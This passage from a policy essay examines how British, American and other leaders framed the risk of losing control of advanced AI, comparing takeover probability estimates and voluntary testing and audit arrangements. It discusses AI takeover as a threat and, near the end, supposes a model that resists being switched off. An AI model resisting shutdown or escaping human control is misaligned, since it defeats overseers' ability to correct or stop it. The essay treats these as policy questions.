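Other critics think Sunak made the danger sound smaller than it is. They argue that nobody derived "unlikely" from evidence, and that a government that believes it will put off difficult decisions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, made a similar criticism of the British government five months before Sunak's speech. According to The Independent's *AI pioneer warns UK is failing to protect against ‘existential threat’*, he said the Foreign Office had consulted many people and found loss of control to be "a plausible and extremely high-significance outcome". The government then published a plan for regulating AI, which he summarised as "Nothing to see here" and compared to welcoming a car industry.

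The Prime Minister's spokesman said that June that the government was "not complacent". Russell said the Foreign Office had found the risk "plausible" and extremely significant. By October Sunak had accepted the extreme significance but replaced "plausible" with "unlikely". A 5 percent risk can be both, but calling it "unlikely" suggests that there is time, whereas calling it "plausible" leads listeners to ask what the government is doing. Russell had warned that the technical changes needed to make AI safe would take "time that we may not have".

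Researchers have since made the case more strongly. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50 percent if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and still thinks it exceptionally high with realistic policies. His figure is more than a hundred times the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, although his is for takeover, not extinction. Christiano used to head safety at the American government's AI agency and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks for himself. Zvi quotes him in *AI #194* as seeing a material risk of takeover within 6 to 12 months. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and argue in their book that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

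If the chance of losing control of advanced AI is anywhere near 50%, the case for acting on an unlikely disaster is the wrong one to make. Passengers accept that planes occasionally crash and ask for good maintenance, but if half of all flights crashed, they would expect flights to stop. On this view, a register of unlikely emergencies and a programme of voluntary tests are suited to a much smaller risk.

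Defenders of Sunak's wording can reply that he was making a concession to sceptics. His conclusion did not depend on the risk being unlikely, so anyone who thinks it likely has even more reason to act. Because the argument assumes so little, it can persuade people who would never accept Christiano's estimate. But it supports only measures that would be worthwhile at a low probability, such as testing and reporting, and a government can adopt these and feel that it has finished.

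The high estimates also have no better basis than the low ones, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor gave about all such numbers. A warning with a short deadline can fail publicly. Zvi, who takes the danger seriously, expects that if nothing dramatic happens in 2027, some people will treat every warning about AI as discredited. He thinks this would be bad logic, because a forecaster who gives an event a 20 percent chance should expect it not to happen most of the time, but it would probably still be politically effective.

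More alarming language may not lead to more action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that messages about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. After testing messages on 1,063 people, the paper favours talking about nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

Britain's record only partly supports the objection. Kyle dropped "unlikely" in February 2025, but 21 months later the standards AISI was planning were still voluntary. Something else must have contributed to the delay, such as the wish for investment or the fear of falling behind. Leaders have also been able to call for stronger rules without settling how likely loss of control is. In September 2026 Alexander Stubb, the President of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the Prime Minister of Norway, announced a declaration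 calling for compulsory tests before release and a legal ban on models that fail them.

### Governments that reject the conclusion

The American government has taken the opposite position. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He also said that when a large established company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

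Vance did not argue that loss of control was impossible or harmless, so he left steps 1 and 2 of Sunak's argument unchallenged. His remark about established companies was an attack on step 3, the appeal to the developers' warnings. His main argument was against step 5. He thought that acting on the risk carried a larger danger, that of losing AI's benefits and the lead in building it. This is also a precautionary argument, and like Sunak, he gave no probability for the loss he feared.

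President Donald Trump wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Taken at face value, this means he accepts more of Sunak's argument than Vance did, because he concedes that AI needs some control and gives the responsibility to a national leader, as in step 4. He denies that the responsibility calls for rules, institutions or agreements between countries. But even a clever president can't stop an AI system that nobody has told him about, and the purpose of requiring companies to report incidents is to inform him. The companies' models may also remain in use after he leaves office.

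In practice his government has not relied on the president alone. It still funds a counterpart to Britain's AISI with about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV. Later that September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company.

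By signing, Trump accepted that the risk deserves precautions, which is most of what Sunak wanted in step 5. He and Sunak disagree over step 4, about who has to take them. An outside auditor partly addresses Sunak's complaint that developers alone were testing their products. But Sunak also thought that keeping people safe was a job for governments, and the accord is voluntary. If an auditor found that a model resisted being switched off, the company could still release it without breaking any legally enforceable promise.
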